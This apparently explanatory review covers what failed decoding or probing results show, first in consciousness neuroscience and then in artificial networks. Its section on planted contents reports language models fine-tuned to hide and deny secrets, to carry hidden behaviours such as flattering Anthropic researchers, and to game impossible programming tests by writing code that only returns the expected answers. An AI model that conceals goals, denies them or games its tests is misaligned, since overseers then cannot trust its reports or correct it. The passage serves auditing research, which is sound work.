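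IIT also had an unfavourable null result. Its supporters had predicted that early visual areas and areas selective for faces or objects would stay synchronised for as long as a picture was visible, but the consortium did not find this. IIT's supporters replied that only 12 intracranial electrodes lay in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in PFC. This is a fair objection, and the intracranial Bayes factors were modest, from 1.15 to 4.9. By the same reasoning, though, even 472 electrodes can be too few if each one averages away the difference in question.

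### Pointers to content stored elsewhere

Dehaene's reply assumes that PFC holds the details of what people see. In 2024 the philosopher Ned Block argued in *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?* that prefrontal theories do not need this assumption. Block favours the view that conscious perception depends on sensory areas, but thinks that both sides have overstated the importance of prefrontal decoding.

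The alternative borrows the idea of a pointer from computer science, where it means a stored address for data held elsewhere. Visual areas might hold the picture, while PFC activity indicates which visual representation is currently available for thought and speech. Some supporters of higher-order theories, which hold that a perception is conscious because another mental state is about it, already accept a version of this idea. Block suggests that workspace theorists could adopt it too. Ignition would then activate a pointer, which other systems would use to retrieve the content.

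If the prefrontal cortex (PFC) holds only pointers to content stored in visual areas, a failure to decode that content from PFC need not count against prefrontal theories. But a pointer can still carry information about content, depending on how the visual areas store it. For example, if two groups of visual neurons store different contents, PFC activity that identifies which group holds what a person is seeing also carries information about what they see.

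| How visual areas store the two contents | Pointer for the first | Pointer for the second | Can PFC activity distinguish them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In different groups of neurons | group 1 | group 2 | yes |
| As different patterns in the same group | group 1 | group 1 | no |

Faces and objects activate partly different areas of visual cortex, so pointers to them would probably differ. Left-facing and right-facing versions of a face may be different patterns in the same area, so the pointer could be identical for both. This model would produce the Cogitate results, in which category could be decoded from PFC but orientation could not. That only weakly supports pointers, because the results were already known and an intermingled code for orientation would also explain them.

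Other possibilities, according to Block, are that PFC might represent abstract contents such as "face" directly and use pointers for the details, or that participants might have been more interested in faces than in their orientation. Block also allows that finer measurements could detect orientation in PFC.

### Successful decoding and later thought

Block also argues that successful decoding from PFC may reflect thoughts about a stimulus rather than the experience of it. Removing the need to report does not prevent such thoughts. A monkey watching moving stripes with nothing else to do may notice or categorise their direction, and a classifier could detect that. Block calls this the "bored monkey" problem.

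Some evidence for it comes from an EEG experiment by Sergent and colleagues, in which people heard vowels in noise. In some sessions they had to identify the vowels, and in others they did unrelated tasks while the vowels continued. During the unrelated tasks, the experimenters occasionally asked participants what was on their minds. Only 19% of answers were "the sound", rising to 33% for the clearest vowels. This answer was more common when the vowel had set off widespread brain activity that included part of PFC.

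The researchers took the activity as a sign that people were aware of the sound, but Block points out that it could equally be a sign that they were thinking about it. At sound levels where people identified about 95% of the vowels when asked to, they mostly did not mention the sound during other tasks. They may have heard the vowels in the background during those tasks without the widespread activity. But people can hear less well, or not at all, when concentrating on something else, so their accuracy in identifying the vowels does not establish what they heard during the other tasks.

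*Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings from inside the human brain, describes a 2025 experiment by Stockart and colleagues that tested the same issue with faint faces. They trained classifiers to tell seen faces from unseen ones, using recordings made while patients pressed a button as soon as they saw a face. When patients had to delay their response, the classifiers still worked in every region examined, including frontal cortex. In a third part, patients gave no reports and the faces appeared at two intensities. People would presumably see the stronger faces more often. Classifiers could tell the two intensities apart using activity in ventral visual cortex, but not in parietal or frontal cortex.

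This null result has an unusually good control, because classifiers for the same region had worked when patients gave reports. It fits the idea that much of the decodable activity in frontal cortex concerns what people do with a perception. However, the classifiers had learned whatever best separated seen from unseen faces on trials with reports, so they could have missed a weaker signal that accompanied seeing a face. The two intensities also changed only how often people were likely to see a face, so the difference to detect was smaller than the one between seen and unseen faces.

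Three laboratories found that activity in frontal and parietal areas lasted only a few hundred milliseconds while people looked attentively at a picture for up to a second and a half. According to Block, some researchers have therefore taken seriously the idea that people are conscious of such a picture only briefly, although they report seeing it throughout. But decoding could also stop succeeding because the signal had become too weak to detect or because PFC had switched to a pointer, so that conclusion would need much better evidence.

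### Whether a pointer theory is testable

A theory becomes harder to test if its supporters count successful decoding in its favour but treat failure as irrelevant, and doing both violates the rules of probability. Suppose that supporters of GNWT give a 60% chance that orientation will be decodable from PFC, and their rivals give 30%. Success would then favour GNWT by 2 to 1, and failure would favour its rivals by 70/40, or 1.75 to 1. If GNWT's supporters adopt pointers and lower their estimate to 30%, neither result favours either side. Workspace theorists who rely on the pointer reply therefore have to give up much of the support they have claimed from past decoding.

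The theory can still make predictions if its supporters specify what the pointers refer to. In the simple model above, PFC activity should distinguish contents that visual areas store in different places, such as identical faces on the left and right of the screen. It should distinguish less well between contents that share a location. Failure to distinguish contents stored in different places would count against the model, provided the experimenters had shown that they could detect pointers. Block lists how to find pointers in PFC as an open question, so nobody yet has a suitable positive control.

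Researchers can also interfere with PFC and see whether experience changes. When doctors electrically stimulate visual areas in awake patients, the patients often see something or report a change in what they are looking at. Block and colleagues surveyed studies of PFC stimulation and found no reliable changes in what people perceived, apart from exceptions such as smells. If conscious perception depended on pointers in PFC, one might expect stimulation to weaken a pointer or redirect it to something else.

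This is a null result too, as Block acknowledges. A small current may not disrupt a pointer spread over many neurons, or it may impair the patient's ability to notice and report the change. Silencing much of PFC would be a more direct test. Supporters of IIT expect the experience of faces to survive, but it should not if conscious perception requires prefrontal pointers. Experimenters would have to silence PFC on both sides of the brain and test vision quickly, since the monkeys with a silenced parietal area compensated within a few hundred trials. They would also need a sign of conscious vision that does not depend on PFC, to distinguish an animal that had stopped seeing from one that could no longer respond.

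## Probes tested on artificial networks whose contents are known

Nobody has an independent way to check whether the human prefrontal cortex holds the orientation of a face or only a pointer to it. But researchers can train an artificial neural network to compute something and confirm from its answers that it does, before testing whether their methods find it inside the network.

An artificial neural network is made of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the result, called its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer gives the right answers. To train a probe, a researcher fixes the weights, runs the network on many labelled inputs and records one layer's activations for each. The researcher then trains and tests the probe, which is a classifier, on these activations as in brain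 decoding.

Two of the four conditions for decoding are much easier to meet in artificial networks. The researcher can record every unit exactly and can often generate as many examples as the probe needs. But the probe may still miss the content because it is in another layer, is inactive on the chosen inputs, or takes a form that the probe can't decode.

### Simple and complex features in the same layer

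In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to answer two questions about a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was whether one particular digit was 1. The hard question was whether four other digits added up to an odd number. The remaining 27 digits were irrelevant. The hard question extends the exclusive-or example to four inputs, so no weighted sum of the digits can answer it.

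After training, the network answered both questions perfectly on new strings. It computed each answer as a weighted sum of the activations in its second-to-last layer, which must therefore have held both features in a form that a linear classifier could decode.

In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) then predicted every unit's activation in that layer from the value of each feature alone and calculated what share of the total variance the predictions captured. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%.

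This is partly because the network learned the easy feature first. Even before training, a linear classifier could read that feature from the layer with at least 98% accuracy. The easy feature's share of the variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while it was learning the hard one. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap between the two features narrowed but did not close.

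The other reason is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To compute whether exactly one of two digits is 1, it can check for "either but not both", or it can check separately for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". These methods produce different intermediate activations, but the original measure included only the variance explained by the final answer. The researchers also measured the variance explained by every possible combination of the relevant digits. With this broader measure, and with the hard feature trained first, the gap disappeared.

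Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them, although the network computed both perfectly. In transformers, the type of network used in most language models, features the network had to output earlier tended to explain more variance.

The easier feature did not always dominate. Some image networks represented colour most strongly, as expected, but others represented shape more strongly even though they had learned colour first. Some training settings also gave the small network a slight bias towards the hard feature. A researcher therefore can't assume that a weak signal belongs to a complex feature.

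A researcher cannot assume that a weak signal is unimportant. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the difference between the activations predicted with a feature present and with it absent, then added multiples of this difference to the layer's activations. They could reverse the network's answer about either the easy or the hard feature on every input without changing its answer about the other. The hard feature required a smaller change because the activations for its two values were closer together.

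### Effects on decoding and comparisons between systems

A linear probe with access to the whole layer can find both features, since the network's last step also finds both. The probe is more likely to miss the hard feature when the recording is noisy.

Suppose a measurement adds equal random noise in every direction, the two features occupy separate directions, and nothing else in the layer interferes. If the easy feature explains 50% of the variance and the hard one 5%, the easy feature's signal is √10, or about 3.2, times as large as the hard one's. The table shows the best accuracy a linear classifier could reach at three levels of noise, and how often an experiment with 100 independent test trials would miss the hard feature.

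| Accuracy for the easy feature | Accuracy for the hard feature | Probability of a null result for the hard feature |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | about 1% |
| 80% | 60% | about 34% |
| 70% | 57% | about 65% |

In the last row, an experimenter who used the easy feature as a positive control would almost always detect it but would miss the hard feature about two times out of three. The network uses both features equally well, so the control would make the experimenter too confident in a null result for the hard feature.

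Simplifying the data can have the same effect even without noise. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activations vary most, and researchers often keep only the first few. When Lampinen and colleagues kept two, the network was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance unless they kept at least four. Training the network on more easy features moved the hard one to components that explain less of the variance.

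Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for studying language models, might have a similar weakness. They describe each activation pattern as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They are trained to reconstruct the activations accurately, which favours features with high variance. Lampinen and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it.

The imbalance can also affect which feature a successful classifier detects. When the easy and hard features both predicted a new label reliably and equally well, classifiers trained on the network's activations relied mainly on the easy one. Similarly, the classifier for living things in the earlier example might have been detecting size.

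Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems without training a classifier. For each system, the researcher measures how similar the activity patterns are for every pair of inputs, then compares the two sets of similarities. By this measure, networks trained on both the easy and the hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. In another test, two networks trained on the same pair of hard features looked less similar to each other than to networks that computed only easy features.

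Networks that compute the same hard feature in different ways can look unrelated, so a low similarity score is weak evidence that two systems compute different things.

RSA is also a common way to compare artificial networks with brains. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers often use the match between two people's brain activity as the best score a model could achieve. If people represent some features in incompatible ways, this practice treats part of what their brains compute as noise, and a model could reach the maximum score without those features. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim to know whether brains have the same biases as their networks.

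### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them first. Lampinen and colleagues use it as the limiting case of a system that uses information without holding it in a readable form.

A toy version can determine whether a sum is odd. Suppose the secret digits are 1 and 1, and the random keys are 1 and 0. Each digit is encrypted by adding its key and writing 1 if the result is odd and 0 if it is even, which gives 0 and 1. A computer can add these encrypted digits without the keys to get the encrypted answer, 1. Adding both keys to that answer decrypts it. The result, 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, is even, as is the sum of the secret digits.

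Fully homomorphic encryption allows any calculation to be done on encrypted data. Each intermediate result is also encrypted, and decrypting it gives the corresponding result of the ordinary calculation. A probe without the decryption key would give a null result at every step, although the system was using the content throughout. In versions with a public key, the encrypted data and that key together mathematically determine the content, but more data or a more flexible classifier would not help the probe recover it unless the classifier could break the encryption.

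This proves that a system can compute with information that no practical probe could find, but not that such systems are likely. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical constraints may push brains and trained networks towards simpler formats.

### Three earlier tests of probes

Researchers had already used artificial networks to study the opposite problem, in which a probe succeeds for the wrong reason. A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn a task the network never learned.

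Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect memorisation in probes for parts of speech. They assigned each word a random tag, the same one in every sentence, and trained another probe to predict these tags. Since the tags were arbitrary, a probe should be able to learn them only by memorising which tag went with which word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. Linear probes were about as accurate as more flexible ones on the real tags, but more selective.

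The method soon drew criticism. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that the control task is unlike real language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring description length instead, which does not require tuning the probe to make it selective. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored about 94% on the real tags and 74% on the random ones. It was the least selective method tested by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite. The conflict may have arisen because the network's activations made even the random tags easy to learn.

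Control tasks are still used. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies them to probes that predict which internal states, copied from a language model's step-by-step reasoning, will lead to a correct answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls.

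Low selectivity is different from a null result. A probe that scores 95% on real tags and 93% on random ones is clearly good at memorising, but the layer may still encode the real tags. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise treats the source of a probe's success as unclear when selectivity is low.

The second test was whether networks hold properties that they don't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander and colleagues (2020) trained networks on versions of a language task that either did or did not require a grammatical property, such as a verb's tense or whether its subject was singular. Probes decoded the property about equally well in both cases. The same was true when the networks learned their representations of words from scratch, so the information had not simply come from earlier training. In an experiment with artificial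 data, probes could also decode a property that the researchers had inserted at random into half of the inputs. Lampinen's untrained network is an even simpler example, because a classifier could decode the easy feature before any training.

The third test was to remove a property and see what changed, much as experimenters silence part of a brain. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. They found no correlation between how well a probe could decode a property and how much removing that property affected the model's predictions.

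In the toy example with two voxels, replacing each value with the average of the two turns both the left-tilt pattern (6, 4) and the right-tilt pattern (4, 6) into (5, 5). This removes the difference that the classifier used, so no classifier could tell the patterns apart, but their overall level of activity is unchanged.

Removing information from a network is far more precise than injecting a drug into a brain, but a lack of effect is still hard to interpret. If the researcher removes only what a linear probe can find, information held in an exclusive-or code could survive and still guide behaviour. A positive effect is also limited as evidence. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky noted in the paper discussed earlier that removing part-of-speech information from an early layer would harm a network even if the network only processed that information several layers later.

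Lampinen and colleagues add that researchers usually intervene on features they have already found, often with methods that favour high-variance features. These experiments can confirm that a feature matters without revealing features the methods missed. A strong intervention may also overwhelm other features that normally contribute, so the chosen one looks like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full account of what the system can do and checking which abilities the known features don't explain.

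### Facts and goals planted in language models

Researchers can also plant a particular fact or goal in a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, created three kinds of model this way. One gave hints about a secret word without ever stating it, one answered questions as if it knew the user's gender, and one followed instructions hidden in code. All three had also learned to deny or withhold the secret. Before searching for the secrets, the researchers confirmed that the models used the secrets about as well as an ordinary model told them directly.

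Four other studies measured how often internal methods could find planted contents:

- Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the activations of 33 fine-tuned models with those of the originals. They gave the differences to an AI agent, which tried to work out what the models had learned.
- Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. They tested these "oracles" on secret words and on facts about fictional people.
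- Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a hidden preference for Russia's interests, in 56 models. An AI agent searched for them with various tools and could make ten guesses.
- Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested whether an oracle became better at finding a secret word if it had trained on the model that held it.

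| Study | Planted content and method | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | General subject of the fine-tuning, from activation differences | 91% | 9% |
| Minder and colleagues | The same, but with specific details | 30% | 70% |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Secret word, with an oracle | 21% | 79% |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Facts about fictional people, with oracles for open models | about 14% | about 86% |
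| Sheshadri and colleagues | Behaviours planted with documents, average of five internal tools | 47% | 53% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Behaviours planted with example conversations, same tools | about 34% | about 66% |
| Bersia and Gaintseva | Secret word, with an oracle trained on the original model | 94% | 6% |
| Bersia and Gaintseva | Secret word, with an oracle trained on a model holding that word | 35% | 65% |

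The percentages are not directly comparable, because some are shares of models and others are shares of attempts or questions. The agents in two of the studies could also chat with the model, so their success was not due to the internal methods alone. In Minder's study, an agent that could only chat identified the general subject for 39% of the models, even with ten times as many exchanges. In *AuditBench*, an agent that could only chat found 40% of the behaviours planted with documents, so the internal tools added only about 7 percentage points. The *AuditBench* figures in the table come from the models that were trained less strongly against admitting their behaviour. On the models trained more strongly, the agent did slightly worse with internal tools than without them.

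Some misses probably occurred because the content was not active at the time. A model asked directly for its secret word can refuse without using the word. Cywiński and colleagues give this as the reason their internal methods did less well on direct questions, where almost nothing revealed the word. One *AuditBench* model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No internal tool helped the agent find this, perhaps because the tools examined activations from general questions that gave the model no reason to treat the user differently. The agent usually succeeded with another tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the model then produced users who said they worked at Anthropic.

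The method that reads the activations can also fail when the content is active. Bersia and Gaintseva expected an oracle trained on a model's activations to specialize in that model, but it became worse at naming the model's secret word while remaining better at naming those of other models. A linear probe still detected the word inside the oracle well above chance. When the researchers undid the oracle's training in only its middle layers, its answers became more likely to include the word. The oracle's answers alone would have suggested that the word was missing, even though both the model and the oracle held it.

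A correct reading may not lead to the right conclusion. One *AuditBench* model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. This counts as a failure in the table, even though the agent had the useful information.

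In the experiment with fictional people, the way the facts were planted may partly explain the poor result. The models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance when the researchers rephrased the questions as yes-or-no questions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the facts may not have been robustly encoded in the activations. An oracle for a different model, Claude Haiku 3.5, found 35% of the facts, which might reflect how that model learned them or how its oracle was trained.

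### How closely planted contents resemble ordinary learning

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can make contents unusually easy to find. Minder and colleagues detected the subject from models' activations on the first few words of unrelated web text, where the models had no reason to use it. They suspected the models had learned to keep the subject active all the time because every training example was about it. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations that pointed towards the subject with the corresponding part from the original model. Predictions of the fine-tuning text got worse in all three models tested, while predictions of ordinary text improved in two of them.

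Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data greatly reduced these traces. Even one ordinary example for every ten about the subject clearly reduced them, though some models then learned the planted facts less well. Broad training to follow instructions and hold conversations left little or no detectable trace. Cywiński and colleagues found a similar problem in an earlier version of their experiment, in which the training data had no unrelated conversations and methods that examine the model's internals were unrealistically good at finding the secret word.

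Researchers also plant facts differently from how models normally encounter them. Slocum and colleagues (2025) report in *Believe It or Not* that artificial documents work best when they state the fact directly and agree with one another, while realism matters much less. Ordinary training data are more varied and often contradictory.

These differences suggest that the higher success rates would be lower for facts and goals that a model acquired in ordinary training. But Lampinen's results partly suggest the opposite, because networks tend to represent features more strongly if they learned them early and the features appeared often in training. A fact that appears throughout training might therefore be easier to find than one added at the end with a few hundred examples. Nobody can yet say which effect is larger, since researchers rarely know exactly what an ordinarily trained model has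 learned.

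## What a negative probe result in an artificial network supports

Even so, researchers can infer more from a probe's failure than from a brain decoder's, because several common reasons that brain decoders fail do not apply to networks.

| Reason for missing a content | Brain | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| The recording averages many neurons together | Severe with fMRI, EEG and MEG | Avoidable, since researchers can record every unit |
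| Noise | Large | Almost none, since the same input gives nearly the same activations every time |
| Too few examples | Common | Rare, unless the concept itself seldom comes up |
| The content has a form that the probe can't read | Possible | Possible |
| Researchers look in the wrong place or at the wrong moment | Common, since electrodes sample little tissue and scanners are slow | Avoidable in principle, but researchers often test only some layers and words |
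| The content is not in the activity at that moment | Possible | Possible |

Researchers often average a network's activations over a whole text before training a probe. This can cancel out a difference that is present in the individual activations, just as a voxel can hide a difference between neurons by pooling their signals.

Complete recordings also do not guarantee understanding. Biologists mapped all the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans*, but He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note that the map alone was not enough to explain the worm's behaviour. Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, similarly notes that all of a language model's components can be inspected, but the principles by which they work together remain unclear.

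### Information that is present but hard to read

A null result in a brain may mean that the recorded activity carries no information about the content. A null result in an artificial network seldom means this, because two different texts almost always produce different activations. Given unlimited examples, a flexible enough probe could therefore recover from the activations anything that follows from the text itself. For example, the activations for a whole paragraph almost certainly determine whether it contains an odd number of letters, but an ordinary probe would probably fail to detect this. The failure would mean that the answer was not in a form the probe could decode.

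*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) formalizes the asymmetry between a probe's success and its failure. If a probe gives different outputs for two inputs, the network's activations for them must differ. If it gives the same output, the activations may or may not differ. In the earlier exclusive-or example, a probe that only added the two neurons' rates would output 30 for both (10, 20) and (20, 10). The paper concludes that a probe can prove that a distinction is present, but can prove that it is absent only if the probe preserves all the information in the activations it reads. A probe that reduces thousands of activations to a yes or a no loses nearly all of that information.

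A negative probe result does not prove that a network lacks a representation of a concept, but it is evidence that the representation is absent if the probe usually detects concepts of that kind.

### Where a probe can still miss a concept

The form of the code is the easiest of the remaining problems to test, because researchers can train a more flexible probe on the same activations. *PoolBench* (2026) compares linear probes with small neural-network probes in three language models. Both kinds of probe were almost perfect on easy concepts and near chance on hard ones, such as some syntactic concepts. The paper concludes that the hard concepts were not merely difficult for linear probes. This is good evidence that the hard concepts were not encoded in a form that the flexible probe could have learned from the available examples. But if both probes used the same averaged activations, neither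 could detect information that the averaging had removed.

The result can also depend on which layer and word a researcher tests. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, a user claimed to feel great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. Two versions of the message differed by only one digit, which made the dose either 1,000 mg or a life-threatening 8,000 mg. At that digit, the early layers showed no clear difference in activity related to terror. The difference grew in later layers and peaked at the marker that opens the model's reply. A researcher who had tested only an early layer at the digit would have reported a null result.

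The inputs matter as well, because a probe cannot find a concept that never comes up in them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses Wikipedia articles to test features inside small language models, and it classes 191 features as untestable. For 141 of them, the relevant concept never occurred in the articles reserved for the test, and for the other 50 it occurred in too few places. Counting these features as null results would have been a mistake.

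Language models can also leave information where it is until they need it. They process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and a mechanism called attention lets them fetch information from earlier tokens while processing a later one. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models short texts about objects in seven boxes. Each text described what the boxes held, described changes to the contents of some boxes, and ended with an incomplete sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

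Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations at the final "the". In CodeLlama-13B, probes trained to identify which box held each object were right less than 30% of the time for objects the text had mentioned, where chance was about 12%. Probes trained to detect only whether an object was in the box named at the end were right almost 90% of the time, where chance was 50%. Tang and colleagues concluded that the model gathers the relevant information about a box once the text names it, rather than keeping track of every box as it processes the text.

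Someone who probed for the contents of Box 4 at the end of a sentence about Box 1 would therefore find little, even though the model might have answered a question about Box 4 correctly. This resembles the silent storage proposed for working memory, except that researchers know the information needed to work out the contents is in the activations at earlier tokens. Tang and colleagues also could not decode a box's new contents from the phrases that changed them, so the model may not represent the current contents of Box 4 anywhere until it needs them.

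Because researchers know how a network's parts connect, they can work out where information would have to pass. In a standard language model, each layer's only input is the previous layer's activations at the current and earlier tokens. One layer's activations at all of those tokens therefore contain all the information about the text that is available to later layers, much as the retina contains all the information about an image that is available to the cortex. A probe at a single token reads only a small part of this information.

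Later layers can still add knowledge of their own, because a network stores what it has learned in its weights. For example, the *AuditBench* model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers had that tendency in its weights all along, but the tendency probably made little difference to its activations in conversations with anyone else. Researchers can inspect every weight but can't yet work out from the weights everything a model would do.

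### Four claims that a null result might support

Researchers can draw conclusions of very different strength from the same failed probe. The table starts with the weakest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This probe found nothing | Accuracy near chance on new examples, with a statement of the smallest effect that the test could reliably have detected |
| The concept is not linearly readable here, on these inputs | Enough training examples, and a check that the probe detects a linear signal of known strength added to the same activations |
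| The network does not represent the concept | Failures with linear and flexible probes across layers and tokens, on inputs that call for the concept, using methods that usually find similar concepts known to be present |
| The network does not compute or use the concept | Poor performance on tasks that require the concept, despite serious attempts to bring the ability out, or unchanged behaviour after researchers remove every form of the concept they can find |

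According to *Excess Separability* (2026), researchers generally agree that a negative probe result shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point. A single negative result may not show even that, because a probe with too few training examples can miss a linear signal that is there.

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) recommends stating the smallest detectable effect in the same sentence as the null result. With 1,000 independent test examples, for instance, a researcher could write that the test would have detected an accuracy of 55% about 93% of the time. The paper also advises calculating the smallest detectable effect before running the experiment, because the number of examples needed may be more than the researcher can obtain.

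The box experiment shows why it helps to separate representation from use. It gives fairly good evidence that the final token has no linearly readable record of all seven boxes, but no evidence that the model cannot use the contents of any particular box. The narrower probes succeeded, which shows that the model gathers those contents when asked.

Researchers often test whether a network uses some content by deleting the direction that a probe relies on. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that unchanged performance after the deletion does not show that the network made no use of the content. Suppose two units are both high for past-tense verbs and low for present-tense ones, and a probe relies entirely on one of them. Deleting that unit's contribution would leave the other intact, so the model could perform as well as before. The remedy is to train a new probe after the deletion. If the new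 probe succeeds, the deletion has not removed the content.

In every pretrained model the paper examined, the layer where a probe worked best came later than the layer where deletion did the most damage. A researcher who deletes a direction only at the best layer for probing may therefore intervene after the network has used the content.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) applies the same caution to experiments that test whether a model's explanations of its answers draw on what really influenced those answers. It treats a negative result as showing only that the influence is "not established", because one intervention at one place and strength leaves other pathways untested. That is a sensible default for a single intervention, but it would be too strict as a permanent rule. If a series of interventions reliably reveals known influences, its failure to find another is informative.

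### Planted concepts as positive controls

In an artificial network, researchers can run the positive controls that brain researchers usually lack. For example, they can plant 20 concepts, one in each of 20 copies of a model, confirm from each copy's answers that it uses its concept, and then apply the same probing method to every copy. The share of planted concepts that the method finds estimates how often it would find another concept of this kind. A probe can miss a planted concept because detectability (q) is low or because there is too little data, so the share reflects both.

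If the method finds 18 of the 20, its detection rate q is about 0.9, and a null result favours absence over presence by at most about 10 to 1. If it finds only 10, the limit is 2 to 1.

Twenty cases leave a lot of uncertainty. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the true share and the limits that they imply.

| Concepts found | Limit on the ratio favouring absence | 95% interval for the true share | Range of limits |
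|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 2 | 27% to 73% | 1.4 to 3.7 |
| 18 of 20 | 10 | 68% to 99% | 3.2 to about 80 |
| 20 of 20 | none | 83% to 100% | 5.9 to no limit |

Laplace's rule allows for this uncertainty. With 18 successes out of 20, it estimates the probability of success as 19/22, which lowers the limit from 10 to 7.3. With 20 out of 20, the estimate is 21/22 and the limit is 22.

False alarms reduce the ratio too. If a method with a q of 0.9 also gives a positive result in a quarter of models that lack the concept, a null result occurs 75% of the time when the concept is absent and 10% of the time when it is present. The ratio is then 7.5 to 1 instead of 10 to 1.

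The most serious objection to these controls is that planted concepts may be easier to find than learned ones, as the traces left by narrow fine-tuning suggest. If the method finds 90% of planted concepts but only 45% of those learned in ordinary training, a null result for a learned concept favours absence by at most about 1.8 to 1. The controls are still useful because a method that misses most planted concepts has probably failed an easy test, so researchers can discount its null results without knowing how hard learned concepts are to find. But a high score on planted concepts leaves it uncertain how well the method finds learned ones. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by planting concepts in more natural ways, for example by spreading examples of them thinly through the original training data.

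Controls may not carry over even from one layer to another. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tests whether removing a direction from a model's activations harms its predictions about a concept. The positive control removed a direction chosen because it directly affects how strongly the model predicts the concept's word, so the test should have detected the damage.

| Model and layer | Cases | Control detected | Control had the wrong effect |
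|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, layer 4 | 94 | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160m, layer 8 | 110 | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-410m, layer 16 | 102 | 55% | 19% |
| Pythia-410m, layer 8 | 99 | 7% | 93% |

The 7% in the last row is weak evidence about the test's sensitivity, because removing the direction usually failed to do what the researchers intended. They relied on the control only in the smaller model, where it worked as planned. Even there, the test missed about a fifth of the cases at one layer and none at the other, so the score at one layer would not have reliably predicted the score at the other.

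### A search for lasting emotional states

How a conclusion is worded matters, as a null result from Sofroniew and colleagues shows. They found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations for 171 emotion concepts, such as "calm" and "desperate". Activity along these directions followed whichever emotion was relevant at that point in the text, and altering it along some of them changed the model's behaviour. The null result came when they looked for activity that reflected a character's emotion all the time, even while the character was talking about something else.

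Researchers generated dialogues in which a preamble described a character's emotion, then trained a linear probe to classify that emotion, out of 15 possibilities, from activations during the character's turns. In some dialogues the character expressed the emotion, and in others hid it or had no occasion to show it. On held-out dialogues, accuracy ranged from 39% when the character discussed a neutral topic to 83% when the character discussed other people, compared with 6.7% by chance.

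This would count as a clear success in most brain decoding studies. But when the researchers ran the probe on a large collection of ordinary documents, it responded only weakly, and the passages it responded to most strongly had little recognisable emotional content. The researchers suspected that the probe had learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues rather than a general sign of emotion.

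The researchers' suspicion is reasonable, even though a probe for hidden emotion might be expected to pick out passages that look unemotional. The training dialogues also included openly expressed emotion, which is common in ordinary documents, so a probe that had learned the general concept should have responded to it.

The evidence supports the claim that this probe found no lasting emotional state that generalises beyond the probe's training data. It also gives some support to the claim that no such state is linearly readable in the layers studied, though a probe trained on more varied dialogues might have found one. The successful detection of momentary emotions is a weak control, because a lasting background state could easily produce a weaker signal. A better control would be to plant a lasting state in a copy of the model and check whether the same procedure detects it.

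Sofroniew and colleagues leave open the possibility that the model has such a state. They suggest that, if it does, the state is probably nonlinear or stored at earlier tokens, where attention can retrieve it. Another of their experiments makes retrieval plausible. When a text described two people with different emotions and later referred back to one of them, activity for that person's emotion rose again in the later layers.

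### A search for dangerous goals

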